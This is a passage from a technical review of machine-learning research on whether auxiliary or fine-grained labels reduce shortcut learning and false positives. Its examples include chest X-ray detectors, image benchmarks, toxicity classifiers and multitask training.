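The classifier may also be responding to the editing itself. The editor processes the whole image, and Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that it could leave subtle changes human readers can't see. The stress test compared each original only with its six diseased versions, so it doesn't show how much the scores would have risen without added disease. A good control would be to run normal X-rays through the same editor with a prompt for no disease.

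The team reports two checks. The first found that pixel brightness changed only in the anatomical region expected for each finding. The second used saliency maps, which estimate the parts of an image that influence a prediction. When the CXR-14 model scored a finding that the editor had not been asked to add, the maps highlighted the added finding instead of the usual location of the scored one. This supports the shortcut explanation, though the paper cites evidence that saliency maps can look nearly the same after researchers randomise a model's weights.

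### The missing single-finding model

All four models in the stress test cover many findings, so none can serve as a control for the effect of extra labels. The team did train single-finding networks in a pilot with 2,000 and then 5,000 synthetic patients, but compared them with the multi-finding networks only by AUROC. It chose a multi-finding network for the main experiment and did not run the stress test on the others.

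A network trained only on pneumonia might have responded just as strongly to an added effusion, for the reason given in the two-finding example. Models can also learn hidden shortcuts from features that have no label, such as the drains in CXR-14. The study is therefore good evidence that models with many labels can confuse one disease with another, but not that the labels caused the confusion. The results for ElixrB are especially weak evidence about the effect of auxiliary labels, because its developers trained it partly by matching X-rays to text.

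The result weakens the simpler claim that training with a label for every finding is enough for a model to distinguish them. These models had been trained to recognise the findings that the editor added, yet their scores for other findings still rose. The published tests of the 124-label commercial detector don't rule out the same fault.

### Training on edited images

Cooke and colleagues then trained a new network on real CXR-14 scans and 136,000 synthetic ones. They made the synthetic images by generating 10,000 normal X-rays with RoentGen and using the editor to add findings. The new network still predicted several findings at once, but its training data now included many X-rays that were normal except for one added finding and whatever the editor had introduced by accident.

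In the same stress test, the new network's scores for unrelated findings mostly stopped rising. It still predicted pneumonia too often after the editor added a mass, and cardiomegaly too often after the editor added edema. If the improvement is real, developers can remove much of this shortcut without removing any labels, which supports the view that correlations in the data are the main problem. But the network had trained on images from the same editor that produced the test images, so it may just have learned to ignore the traces the editor leaves.

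Tests on real X-rays avoid that problem. The table compares the new network with the TorchXRayVision model trained on CXR-14 alone. Neither network was trained on PadChest, a Spanish dataset.

| AUROC | CXR-14: existing model | CXR-14: with edited images | PadChest: existing model | PadChest: with edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Edema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
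| Pleural effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The gains on CXR-14 range from about 4 to 14 points. The published abstract gives a range of 3% to 19%, which matches the CXR-14 results in the preprint by Cooke and colleagues but not the revised table. On PadChest, the gains are only 1 to 3 points, apart from 11 for hernia and a small loss for masses. Models trained on data from more hospitals often did much better on PadChest. Ark+, for example, scored 0.877 for pneumonia, compared with 0.675 for the new network.

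The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edited images either. Another team trained the existing model, using its own procedure and data split. A fair baseline would be the new network trained the same way on the real scans alone.

Some of the reported results are also inconsistent. The paper describes a CXR-14 cohort of 64,628 scans from 27,713 patients but reports training on 65,315 scans from 20,000 of those patients, more scans than the whole cohort contains. It also gives an AUROC for hernia on MIMIC-CXR, although hernia isn't among the labels it lists for that dataset.

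### A shortcut in the other direction

The new network also made a new kind of mistake, tending to score one finding too low when another was present. Cooke and colleagues attribute this to the synthetic images, because each prompt specified exactly one finding. A network trained on enough of these images can learn that an effusion makes pneumonia less likely, which is as much a shortcut as learning that it makes pneumonia more likely.

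In the two-finding example, a model with this bias would have a lower FPR on the 50 look-alikes, who have only an effusion, but it might miss pneumonia in many of the 450 sicker patients who have both. Any test of edited training images should therefore report recall on patients with several findings as well as false positives on patients with one.

The labels on the synthetic images may have added to the problem. The team didn't know whether each image contained findings the prompt hadn't requested, so it labelled those findings with their average rates from the reader study. An image edited to show cardiomegaly would have a label of 0.46 for edema whether or not it contained any. The network can learn from such labels how often the editor adds edema, but not which images have it. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several findings to the same image, or recalibrating the scores during training.

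### Naming a drain and naming a second disease

Supporters of finer labels can reply that these studies test the wrong kind of label. Saab and colleagues recommend labelling look-alikes, whereas these studies label diseases that often accompany the target and so make it more likely. On this view, a developer worried about false positives for pneumothorax should label the drain, and results from models trained on correlated diseases are little evidence of whether that would work.

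The two kinds of label differ in what a developer can do with them. A pneumothorax score that depends on the drain is clearly faulty, because the drain is a treatment. With a drain label, the developer can test drained patients separately, rebalance the data, or fine-tune the pneumothorax output so that it doesn't depend on drains. A pneumonia score that depends on an effusion is less clearly faulty, since doctors also use one finding as evidence for another.

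In ordinary multilabel training, though, the loss doesn't distinguish confounder labels from disease labels. If drains accompany most pneumothoraces, adding a drain label makes it easier for the model to learn drains as a shortcut for predicting pneumothorax, as Hu and colleagues fear.

A look-alike can still be evidence for the target. Suppose 0.6% of EEG clips contain a seizure onset, and spikes appear in 10% of those clips and 1% of the others. Then about 94% of clips with spikes have no seizure onset, but a spike still raises the probability of one from 0.6% to 5.7%.

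MIMIC-CXR has enough X-rays to test the two accounts against each other. Of the 94,067 scans that Cooke and colleagues selected for the preprint, 18,589 have a label for pneumonia, 15,152 for pleural effusion and 15,738 for support devices such as tubes. Researchers could train identical networks on the same scans, using labels for pneumonia alone, for pneumonia and effusion, and for pneumonia and devices. They could then repeat the three runs on a resampled set in which effusions and devices are equally common in scans with and without pneumonia.

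The main outcome would be the FPR on real X-rays that show an effusion or a device but no pneumonia, with every network set to the same recall. Experts would need to check the test labels, since software extracted the originals from radiology reports. If the effusion label raises false positives only when the findings are correlated, Hu and colleagues are right about the extra risk. If all three networks make about the same number of errors on the original set and improve equally on the resampled one, the correlation causes the errors and the labels are harmless. If the networks with extra labels produce fewer false positives, even on the original set, that would support Saab and colleagues.

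## The conditional view: when finer labels help and when they hurt

In *Should We Always Train Models on Fine-Grained Classes?*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) argue that the effect of extra labels varies from case to case. In their experiments, the same subclass labels raised accuracy on a yes-or-no question when the training set was small and lowered it when the set was large. The effect also depended on which subclasses they grouped as "yes".

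### Small training sets and large ones

Their main example uses K-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of cursive Japanese characters. They chose eight characters and put four in each of two arbitrary coarse classes. One network learned only the coarse class. A second learned to identify the character, and they summed its probabilities within each coarse class. The networks had one hidden layer of ten neurons and about 7,900 parameters each, and they trained each network 30 times from different starting values.

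The network trained on characters was more accurate on new images when there were few training images, but the network trained on coarse classes was more accurate when there were many. The same reversal appeared with handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and in a table of forest data where the task was to predict the type of tree cover from 54 map measurements.

Accuracy on the training images suggests why. When data were scarce, both networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, so the fine labels helped only by improving generalisation. As the training set grew, the fine-trained network began to get the coarse class of some training images wrong, apparently because ten neurons were too few to separate all eight characters without such mistakes.

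Adding neurons has the opposite effect to adding data. Pirovano and colleagues varied the width of the hidden layer while keeping the training set at 1,200 images for the digits dataset and 3,200 for each of the other three. Fine labels helped wide networks and hurt narrow ones. They combined the two results into one ratio, the number of parameters divided by the number of training examples. A ten-neuron network trained on 3,200 K-MNIST images has a ratio of about 2.5. Fine labels tended to help more as the ratio rose, but the ratio at which they began to help differed between datasets, and the results scattered widely around the trend.

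### Boundary redundancy

Some of that scatter could come from how the subclasses are grouped. Suppose a network has to separate animals from vehicles in photographs of cats, dogs, cars and trucks. It can do this by looking for paws and wheels, so training it to tell cats from dogs teaches it a distinction it doesn't need for the coarse task. If it instead has to separate "cat or truck" from "dog or car", it must tell cats from dogs and cars from trucks, so the fine labels mostly teach it distinctions it needs anyway.

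Pirovano and colleagues call this property boundary redundancy. It is high when many boundaries between subclasses are irrelevant to the coarse classification, and low when the fine and coarse boundaries mostly coincide.

They tested the idea by regrouping CIFAR-10 classes in three ways and training networks with 30 hidden neurons. With high redundancy, fine labels did not beat coarse labels at any training set size. With low redundancy, fine labels consistently did better. With intermediate redundancy, fine labels helped only when the training set was small.

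This is relevant to false positives because many negatives in the low-redundancy grouping resemble positives. If the target is "cat or truck", for example, every dog is a negative that looks like a cat. Finer labels helped in that setting but not when the negatives looked nothing like the target, roughly as supporters of labelling look-alikes would expect. But the team reports only overall accuracy, so the gain may not have come from fewer dogs being mistaken for cats.

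### Measuring redundancy with circles

Redundancy is hard to measure in photographs, so the team built a dataset where they could set it exactly. The points lie on K concentric circles in a plane. The circles alternate between coarse class A and coarse class B, and each coarse class has K/2 subclasses.

In the simplest version, each circle is its own subclass. A network has to find the gaps between neighbouring circles to separate the subclasses. These gaps are also the boundaries between A and B, so redundancy is zero.

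Boundary redundancy is the share of a circle's points outside its most common subclass. If 70% of the points belong to one subclass and 30% to another, redundancy is 0.3. The team raised it by mixing subclasses of the same coarse class on each circle. The network then has to distinguish points on the same circle, even though they all have the same coarse label.

Redundancy is highest when all K/2 subclasses are equally common on every circle of their class. Each then takes up 2/K of the circle, so

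maximum boundary redundancy = 1 − 2/K

This is 0.5 with four circles and 0.75 with the eight circles used in the main experiment. The team used 60 hidden neurons for fine labels and 150 for coarse labels to give the networks roughly equal numbers of parameters.

Every version used the same coarse labels, so only the way they were subdivided could cause a difference between the fine-trained networks. As redundancy increased, the fine labels helped less, and their advantage disappeared at smaller dataset sizes. At zero redundancy, fine labels never did worse than coarse ones.

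The circles provide the cleanest evidence for the theory, though fine labels may work through a different mechanism there than on images. The circles contain almost no noise, so a network that fits the training points also classifies new points correctly. Fine labels helped training find the right boundaries on the circles, whereas on K-MNIST they improved generalisation in networks that already fitted the training data.

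### Two practical proxies

Nobody can read the redundancy of an EEG or X-ray dataset off a diagram. Pirovano and colleagues therefore tried two quantities that a developer can calculate before training a network:

- **Accuracy of a linear model.** Train a logistic regression, which can only draw a flat boundary, on the coarse labels. High accuracy suggests that the coarse question is easy and that finer distinctions are unnecessary.
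- **Silhouette score.** For each example, compare its average distance from its own coarse class (a) with its average distance from the other class (b), using (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. A high average means that the classes are well separated.

Across different groupings of eight kinds of clothing, both measures correlated negatively with the gain from fine labels, at −0.62 for the linear model and −0.43 for the silhouette score. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in the gain that each accounts for, about 38% and 18% respectively.

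A bigger problem is that neither proxy uses the fine labels. In the circle dataset, the coarse classes stay the same while redundancy rises from 0 to 0.75, so neither proxy would change. Both measure how hard the coarse classification is. A developer could use them to judge whether seizures are hard to separate from everything else, but not to decide whether to add a label for spikes or a label for sleep.

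### Larger networks and an unexplained reversal

The July 2026 revision of the paper extends the tests to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The team used networks with one and three convolutional layers and a version of AlexNet, a deep image network from 2012. They split eight CIFAR-10 classes either into animals and vehicles or into two mixed groups, with airplanes, dogs, ships and deer in one and trucks, cats, cars and birds in the other. The training sets ranged from 400 to 24,000 images.

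All three networks gained more from fine labels with the mixed grouping, so redundancy matters beyond the simplest networks. In the one-layer network, fine labels again helped more as the number of parameters per image rose. But in AlexNet, which has far more parameters per image, this trend reversed. Pirovano and colleagues suggest that other mechanisms become important in very large networks and leave them for later work.

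Because of this reversal, a developer who knows that a network has many parameters relative to its data can't tell from these results whether finer labels will help more or less.

### Earlier results that fit only partly

The 2019 paper *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* had already found that the benefit of finer labels varied. A team at Carnegie Mellon University trained a network with 36.5 million parameters on 5 to 20 of the coarse groups in CIFAR-100, and the gain almost disappeared as the number of groups increased.

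| Coarse groups | What they contain | Training images | Accuracy, coarse labels | Accuracy, fine labels | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Mammals | 12,500 | 80.53% | 83.22% | 2.69 |
| 10 | Animals and people | 25,000 | 81.42% | 83.44% | 2.02 |
| 15 | Also plants and vehicles | 37,500 | 85.14% | 85.30% | 0.16 |
| 20 | All groups | 50,000 | 85.04% | 85.05% | 0.01 |

According to the team, subclasses add less when there are more coarse groups because the network already has to learn more features to separate them. But the amount of data also quadrupled from the top row to the bottom, and the added groups were less alike. Five groups of mammals are hard to tell apart, but telling a tree from a truck doesn't require knowing the tree's species. The dataset-size and redundancy explanations would each predict the same decline.

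The paper offers one way to separate these explanations. When the team kept all 20 groups but used less than 40% of the images, fine labels again had a clear advantage, so the size of the training set matters even when the number of groups doesn't change.

The 2019 results on CIFAR-10 are harder to reconcile with the newer ones. The team divided the ten classes into two coarse groups in ten different ways, and fine labels did better every time. The gain was smallest for animals against vehicles, at 0.78 points, and reached 2.78 points for a mixed grouping. The order of the gains fits boundary redundancy, but Pirovano and colleagues found no gain for their high-redundancy grouping in networks with 30 hidden neurons. The 2019 network had 18 layers and 11.1 million parameters, so it may have had enough capacity to learn the unnecessary distinctions without hurting its performance.

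The order of the groupings by gain is also less informative than it looks, because fine labels seem to have removed a fairly steady share of errors in this network, and the harder groupings gained more points because they had more errors to remove. With coarse labels, the network got 1.58% of the images wrong for animals against vehicles and 6.56% wrong for the grouping with the largest gain. Fine labels removed 49% and 42% of those errors, respectively. Across all ten groupings, the share ranged from 34% to 49%, and it was highest for animals against vehicles. This pattern can't explain the results for the small networks, where fine labels sometimes reduced accuracy.

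The Carnegie Mellon team also tested whether extra capacity or ordinary regularisation could explain the benefit of fine labels. Adding a layer to the coarse-trained network raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.08 points. Dropout, which randomly disables some features during training to reduce overfitting, raised it by 0.06. Both changes also helped much less than fine labels on two sets of larger photographs, cats against dogs and fruit against vegetables. But on the full CIFAR-100, the extra layer raised accuracy by 1.29 points, while fine labels added almost nothing.

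To predict the gain, the team proposed the average confusion ratio:

average confusion ratio = average confusion between subclasses of different coarse groups / average confusion between subclasses of the same coarse group

A high ratio means that the model tends to confuse subclasses that have different coarse labels, and fine labels generally helped more when the ratio was high. Unlike the two later proxies, the ratio depends on the fine labels. The drawback is that a developer has to train a fine-grained model to calculate it, and could by then simply compare that model with a coarse one.

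### Whether any subdivision will do

Fine labels seem to help partly because they mark real subclasses, not only because they give a network a harder task. The 2019 paper ran a mild test of this on CIFAR-10 by randomising some subclass labels while keeping the animal and vehicle labels correct. With 1% of the subclass labels randomised, the accuracy gain over coarse labels fell from 0.78 points to 0.52, and with 3% it fell to 0.13. With 10%, accuracy was 0.30 points lower than with coarse labels, and with 30% it was 0.70 points lower.

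In 2023, Hong and colleagues ran a fuller comparison using 500,000 photographs of living things from the iNaturalist 2021 dataset. The coarse task was to identify which of 11 broad biological groups each photograph showed. They trained a 34-layer network on one set of labels, then trained it further on the 11 groups. They trained the baseline network on the 11 group labels in both stages, so it had the same amount of training.

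| Labels in the first stage | Number of labels | Error on the 11 groups |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 groups (baseline) | 11 | 5.25% |
| Finer biological groups | 13 | 5.40% |
| Finer biological groups | 1,103 (the best) | 4.79% |
| Finer biological groups | 6,485 | 4.84% |
| Automatic clusters within each group | 22 to 22,528 | 5.14% to 5.37% |
| Automatic clusters across the whole dataset | 22 to 5,632 | 5.42% to 5.60% |
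| Random labels | 22 to 11,264 | 6.10% to 6.61% |
| A different label for every photograph | 500,000 | 6.54% |

Biological labels reduced the baseline's errors by at most about 9%, while random labels increased them by at least 16%. Automatic clusters from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, helped slightly when the team clustered each biological group separately and used few clusters. Clusters that could cut across the 11 groups always did worse than the baseline. The results are averaged over several runs, and most differences are much larger than the variation between runs. A 50-layer network also did better with biological labels and worse with random ones.

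So the subdivision has to be meaningful, at least with this two-stage training. Clusters that crossed the coarse groups were harmful, and multilabel training could have a similar problem because labels such as "movement" can apply to clips with or without a seizure. This evidence is indirect, since the clusters replaced the coarse labels in the first stage, while a multilabel network trains on the target throughout.

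Hong and colleagues also tried subdividing the 1,000 classes of ImageNet1k, a standard photograph collection, into 2,000 to 8,000 automatic clusters. This did not reduce the error rate, which was 23.28% for the baseline and at least 23.4% for every subdivision. Random subclasses did about as well as the clusters. The team attributes this to each class having only about 1,000 images, too few to divide further. The decline in the 2019 table suggests another possible explanation, that a network separating 1,000 classes already learns most of the useful features.

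Labels from an established hierarchy worked better. The team trained a network on the larger ImageNet21k, using labels from different levels of a word hierarchy, then trained it further on ImageNet1k. Accuracy was 82.5% with all 21,843 specific labels, 77.5% with 519 labels and 72.8% with 38. A network trained only on ImageNet1k reached 77.9%, so first training on about ten times as many images did not help when the labels were too coarse. But ImageNet1k has 1,000 classes, so the 38 labels used in the first stage are coarser than the final task itself.

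The living-thing experiment is closer to a detector because it has a yes-or-no answer. The error rate was 6.97% with 519 labels and 6.70% with 2,281. The first 519 labels gave about 70% of the improvement from using all 21,843.

Separating living things from objects is much like separating animals from vehicles, and the iNaturalist groups are natural categories too. Fine labels helped in both cases, although by the intuitive test for redundancy they should have been of little use. Large networks may be less sensitive to redundancy. Two-stage training could also avoid the harm redundancy causes, because the last stage no longer penalises the network for confusing subclasses.

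### What the theory predicts for the seizure detector

The seizure detector from Saab and colleagues shows how hard it is to apply these results. The binary model had about 366,000 parameters and 4.1 million training clips, or about 0.09 parameters per clip. That is low even compared with the small image networks, since a ten-neuron network trained on all 48,000 available K-MNIST images of eight characters would have about 0.17 parameters per image. With so much data per parameter, extra labels should bring little benefit or even do harm unless redundancy is low. Yet the 26-label model did much better than the binary one.

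The number of seizure clips may be a better figure to use than the total number of clips. Only about 25,000 clips had a seizure label, and dividing the parameters by that number gives a ratio of about 14. If only 37% of those labels were correct, as the hospitals' earlier data suggest, there were about 9,300 real seizures and the ratio is 39. By either ratio, the detector was short of data and fine labels should have helped. Pirovano and colleagues' image experiments don't show which count is right, because they used two coarse classes of roughly equal size.

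A theory that predicts harm with one reasonable count and benefit with another doesn't explain much, but it could still be tested. Researchers could discard 90% of the negative clips, keep every seizure, and retrain both models. The ratio based on all clips would rise about tenfold, while the ratio based on seizures would stay at 14. If the advantage of the extra labels grew, the total number of clips would seem to matter. If it stayed the same, the number of seizures would be the better guide.

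Low boundary redundancy could also explain the gain, but the label set doesn't make that look likely. If the 26 classes were mutually exclusive, only 25 of the 325 possible pairs would include seizures. The other 300 would be pairs of non-seizure classes, such as sleep and movement. By contrast, in the CIFAR-10 groupings with four classes on each side, 16 of the 28 pairs crossed the coarse boundary.

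Counting pairs is a crude measure because redundancy depends on where the classes lie in the data. If seizures fall between slow rhythms and movement artifacts, a network has to find both edges of the seizure region to separate slowing from movement, and it needs those same edges for the binary task. This arrangement is plausible for labels that resemble seizures, but much less so for "eyes open".

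The experiments with fewer labels had mixed results. Dropping nine labels, including sleep and open eyes, made almost no difference, which fits the idea that they were redundant. But under the theory, redundant labels should hurt performance when data are plentiful, and removing them brought no improvement. Spikes and slowing, which should have some of the least redundant boundaries, produced less than half of the total gain.

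Label quality is another puzzle. In the 2019 experiment, randomising a tenth of the subclass labels turned a gain into a loss. The technicians' notes are probably noisier than that, yet the extra labels coincided with a large improvement. Either this network was much less sensitive to bad auxiliary labels than the 2019 one, or the improvement had another cause.

Saab and colleagues could calculate an average confusion ratio from their existing 26-label model to see whether the model confuses seizures with other classes more often than it confuses those classes with one another. A low ratio would be evidence against low redundancy as the explanation.

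### Average accuracy and rare look-alikes

All of these image experiments measure accuracy over the whole test set, which can hide large differences on look-alikes. False positives on look-alikes may have fallen even where Pirovano and colleagues record a small drop in accuracy from fine labels, and they could rise even when accuracy improves.

The subclasses in their image experiments were also common. When dogs make up a quarter of the photographs and the target includes cats, a coarse-trained network that confuses the two has a high loss, so training strongly favors learning the difference. In the Stanford recordings, only about 0.2% of clips have a note of a spike. A binary network can fail to learn such a rare group with little increase in its loss, and Hong and colleagues prove that fine labels help in this situation in their simplified model. The crossover to coarse labels might therefore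 come much later for rare look-alikes, or not at all. None of these image experiments varied the rarity of a look-alike while keeping everything else the same.

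## Tests in text, skin images and standard benchmarks

Software that detects abusive comments is known to flag harmless comments that mention gay, black or Muslim people, such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything". Abusive comments often mention these groups, so a detector can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of abuse. A public dataset of 1.8 million online comments makes this problem unusually easy to study, because it has labels for both toxicity (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language) and the identities mentioned.

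About 8% of the comments are toxic. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019) reports that the share is 19% among comments that mention gay or lesbian people, 20% among those that mention black people, and under 6% among those that mention Christians. Comments that mention gay or lesbian people are therefore more than twice as likely to be toxic as the average comment, yet about four in five are harmless. Like spikes on an EEG, these mentions can be mistaken for the target, but they are also evidence for it.

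At least 164,000 of the 1.66 million harmless comments, or about 10%, mention an identity. Such mentions are far more common than noted spikes in the Stanford EEG recordings.

### BPSN AUC

Researchers measure this confusion with BPSN AUC, short for "background positive, subgroup negative". To calculate it for gay people, they keep only the toxic comments that don't mention gay people and the harmless comments that do, then compute AUROC on that set. The result is the probability that a random toxic comment from the set scores higher than a random harmless one, so a lower value means more confusion.

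Subgroup AUC can miss the problem completely because it uses only comments that mention the group. Suppose a detector gives two harmless comments about gay people scores of 0.1 and 0.3, two toxic comments about gay people 0.5 and 0.6, and two toxic comments about other things 0.45 and 0.8. Subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC are both 1. If the detector then adds 0.3 to the score of every comment that mentions gay people, subgroup AUC is still 1 because the order within the group hasn't changed. But one harmless comment now scores 0.6, above the toxic comment at 0.45. BPSN AUC, which compares harmless comments about the group with toxic comments about other things, falls to 0.75 because one of the four pairs is in the wrong order.

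BPSN AUC doesn't use a threshold, so it isn't a false positive rate. A developer could raise BPSN AUC by lowering the toxicity score of every comment that mentions gay people, which would let through more of the abuse aimed at them. A companion measure, BNSP AUC, would reveal this, because it compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't.

### Adding labels for identities

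Vaidya and colleagues trained one network to predict toxicity and nine identities. It uses LSTM layers, which process the words in order and keep a running summary, and an attention layer, which gives some words more weight. The network gives each label an independent probability, and all the labels share every layer up to the final output. This is clearly multilabel training, but it is uncertain whether the 26-label seizure detector was trained this way.

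They compared this network with several that learned only toxicity, and with one that learned five subtypes of toxicity (severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks) instead of the identities. In the table, the bias score is an average of the nine subgroup AUCs, with extra weight on the lowest, and precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic.

| Labels | Overall AUROC | Bias score | Precision | Recall |
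|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only (LSTM with attention) | 0.9696 | 0.9322 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Toxicity and five subtypes | 0.9693 | 0.9317 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Toxicity and nine identities | 0.9709 | 0.9407 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

With 8% of comments toxic, these figures imply that the overall false positive rate fell from about 0.9% to 0.7% with identity labels, while the network detected more of the toxic comments. False positives had been most common for comments about gay, black, Muslim and Jewish people. For these groups, BPSN AUC rose by about 5–7% and subgroup AUC by 3–5%. Because subgroup AUC rose too, the network must have done more than lower the scores of all comments about these groups.

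However, the gains for individual groups don't quite match the bias score. If four of the nine subgroup AUCs rose by 3% and the others stayed the same, the bias score should have risen by more than a point, but it rose by less than one. Either some of the other groups did worse or the team didn't calculate the score as described.

The improvement is probably larger than run-to-run variation. Vaidya and colleagues trained each network five times, testing it on a different fifth of the data each time, and report p-values below 0.05 for the bias score, precision and recall. The four best toxicity-only networks had bias scores within 0.001 of one another, while the network with identity labels scored 0.008 higher than the best of them.

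But the identity labels may not have caused the improvement, because the team also changed the loss:

loss for one comment = weight × [0.6 × toxicity loss + 0.4 × sum of identity losses]

The weight is 3 for a harmless comment that mentions an identity and 1 for any other comment. Training therefore penalised errors on these harmless comments three times as heavily, which could reduce false positives even in a network that isn't trained to predict identity labels. Vaidya and colleagues attribute some of the improvement to the weighting. They don't report results for a toxicity-only network with the same comment weights, which would have separated the effect of the weighting from that of the identity labels.

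If the network with toxicity subtypes used the same weights as the identity network, it could serve as a control, and its failure to improve would be good evidence that the identity labels mattered. The paper describes the two networks as identical in structure but doesn't specify the subtype network's weights.

Most of the identity labels were also guesses. People had labelled identities in only 405,130 comments, so the team trained another network on those and used its predictions for the remaining 1.4 million.

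### Adding labels for kinds of toxicity

Kumar and Kumar (2021), in *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection*, got a more positive result using the same dataset and the same five toxicity subtypes. They trained an LSTM and a convolutional network with and without the subtype labels.

| | Overall AUROC | Average subgroup AUC | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, toxicity only | 0.9627 | 0.8827 | 0.9347 |
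| LSTM, with subtypes | 0.9653 | 0.8841 | 0.9359 |
| Convolutional, toxicity only | 0.9614 | 0.8662 | 0.9296 |
| Convolutional, with subtypes | 0.9628 | 0.8770 | 0.9310 |

Overall AUROC rose by 0.26 points for the LSTM, and BPSN AUC rose for six of the nine identity groups. Kumar and Kumar interpret this as a reduction in false positives. But if each group's score were equally likely to rise or fall, six or more would rise about a quarter of the time. The clearest improvements were for comments about men, Christians and mental illness, whereas the subgroup AUCs had been lowest for comments about black and gay people.

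Kumar and Kumar report no repeat runs, and their other experiments suggest that the 0.26-point gain from the subtypes is well within the variation they should expect. When they trained LSTMs of three sizes with the same word vectors, overall AUROC was 0.9615 for the smallest, 0.9546 for the middle one and 0.9627 for the largest. There is no obvious reason for the middle network to do worst, yet it scored about 0.7 and 0.8 points below the other two, roughly three times the gain from the subtypes. The average subgroup AUC is even less reliable. For what seems to be the same toxicity-only LSTM, the paper gives 0.8827 in one place and figures that average 0.9168 in another.

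Toxicity subtypes are also poor labels for this problem, because they mostly divide the target class and not the negatives. The lack of improvement in the 2019 study is therefore unsurprising, and the small gain in 2021 isn't strong enough to overturn that result.

### A second task that doesn't name the look-alikes

If a network benefits because its labels name the look-alikes, a second task without such labels should help much less. *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues, 2023) tested reconstructing the input, a task that needs no labels. The network has to fill in hidden words in a text or hidden parts of an image.

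They first explain why reconstruction might help, using examples with two features. The label is +1 or −1. The core feature equals the label plus random noise with a variance of 0.6. The spurious feature equals another attribute, also +1 or −1, plus noise with a variance of 0.1. The attribute agrees with the label in 900 of the 1,000 training examples. A linear classifier tends to rely on the spurious feature because it is less noisy.

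Reconstruction favours the core feature. Suppose someone adds further noise to a feature, and a network has to recover the original value by multiplying the noisy one by a weight. The best weight is

(σ² + 1) / (σ² + 1 + variance of the added noise)

where σ² is the variance of the noise the feature already had. If the added noise has a variance of 1, the best weight is 1.6/2.6 = 0.62 for the core feature and 1.1/2.1 = 0.52 for the spurious one. The task favours the core feature only because it varies more, and nothing in the task identifies which feature defines the label. It is therefore unclear what reconstruction would favour in a chest X-ray, where a network has to reproduce the drain as well as the edge of the lung.

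The preference also has no effect unless the two features compete for space in the shared layer. Kulkarni and colleagues used a shared layer with one weight per feature and fixed the total size of the two weights at either 0.1 or 10.

| Worst-group accuracy | Total weight 0.1 | Total weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Target task only | 64.2% | 48.3% |
| Target task and reconstruction | 94.0% | 0.0% |

Adding a second task can be very helpful or very harmful, depending on the capacity of the shared layer. With little capacity, the network had to use features that served both tasks, and worst-group accuracy rose by 30 points. With more capacity, it could represent both features, but the target output still relied on the spurious one. The network then got every example in the worst group wrong, which is much worse than training on the target alone.

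### Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments

Kulkarni and colleagues then tried three standard benchmarks, each with a known misleading feature:

- **Waterbirds** has photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background usually matches the bird. A land bird on water is a look-alike for a water bird.
- **MultiNLI** has pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "not" are the misleading feature.
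- **CivilComments** has about 448,000 comments with labels for toxicity and eight identities. The groups are the 16 combinations of an identity with a toxic or harmless label.

They started with BERT for text and a vision transformer for images, both of which other developers had pretrained by reconstruction. They then fine-tuned each network on the target task and reconstruction together, using the same training data for both. To limit capacity, they penalized the size of the activations in the last shared layer. They also made a version of CivilComments with 5% of the data for detailed tests.

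| Worst-group accuracy (± standard deviation) | Target task only | With reconstruction and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.4% ± 1.4 | 87.5% ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% ± 1.2 | 69.7% ± 1.5 |
| CivilComments | 61.3% ± 2.0 | 68.2% ± 3.2 |
| CivilComments, small version | 67.4% ± 2.1 | 69.4% ± 1.7 |

The baseline for the 6.9-point gain on CivilComments came from another paper, as did the one for MultiNLI. When Kulkarni and colleagues ran both sides of the comparison themselves, on the small version of CivilComments, the gain was only 2.0 points. That gain and the 2.1 points on Waterbirds are each about one and a half times their standard error over five seeds, so neither is convincing alone. Methods that give more weight to difficult examples had similar scores on all three full benchmarks.

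The team also tested the two changes separately. On Waterbirds, reconstruction alone made no difference to accuracy (85.3%), while the penalty alone raised it to 86.4%. On the small CivilComments, reconstruction alone reached 68.5% and the penalty alone lowered accuracy to 66.3%. Only the combination beat the baseline on both datasets. This fits the two-feature simulation, though most of these differences are also within the noise.

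Other second tasks gave mixed results. On Waterbirds, learning to recognise two altered copies of the same image worked about as well as reconstruction, at 87.2%, so a second task can help without labels for the look-alikes. On the small CivilComments, predicting the next word gave 67.3%, no better than the baseline.

Group labels had a much larger effect when Kulkarni and colleagues used them to choose between trained networks. All the figures so far come from networks they selected for high worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires knowing the groups. When they selected for average accuracy instead, the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy on the small CivilComments fell from 67.4% to 51.6%. Using the group labels for selection therefore added about 16 points, eight times the gain from the second task, but lowered average accuracy from 83.9% to 81.4%. A developer who has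 labels for the look-alikes should probably use them for validation before trying them as training targets.

The results also depended on pretraining. On Waterbirds, networks that started from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of 10.1% with the target task alone and 12.0% with reconstruction and the penalty. When the team selected networks by average accuracy, the extra task lowered worst-group accuracy from 4.5% to 1.7%. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that a network can't learn to reconstruct images well from fewer than 5,000 photographs, so the task can't help it learn better features. On the small CivilComments, networks trained from scratch still gained 2.2 points when the team selected them by worst-group accuracy, but only 0.2 when it used average accuracy.

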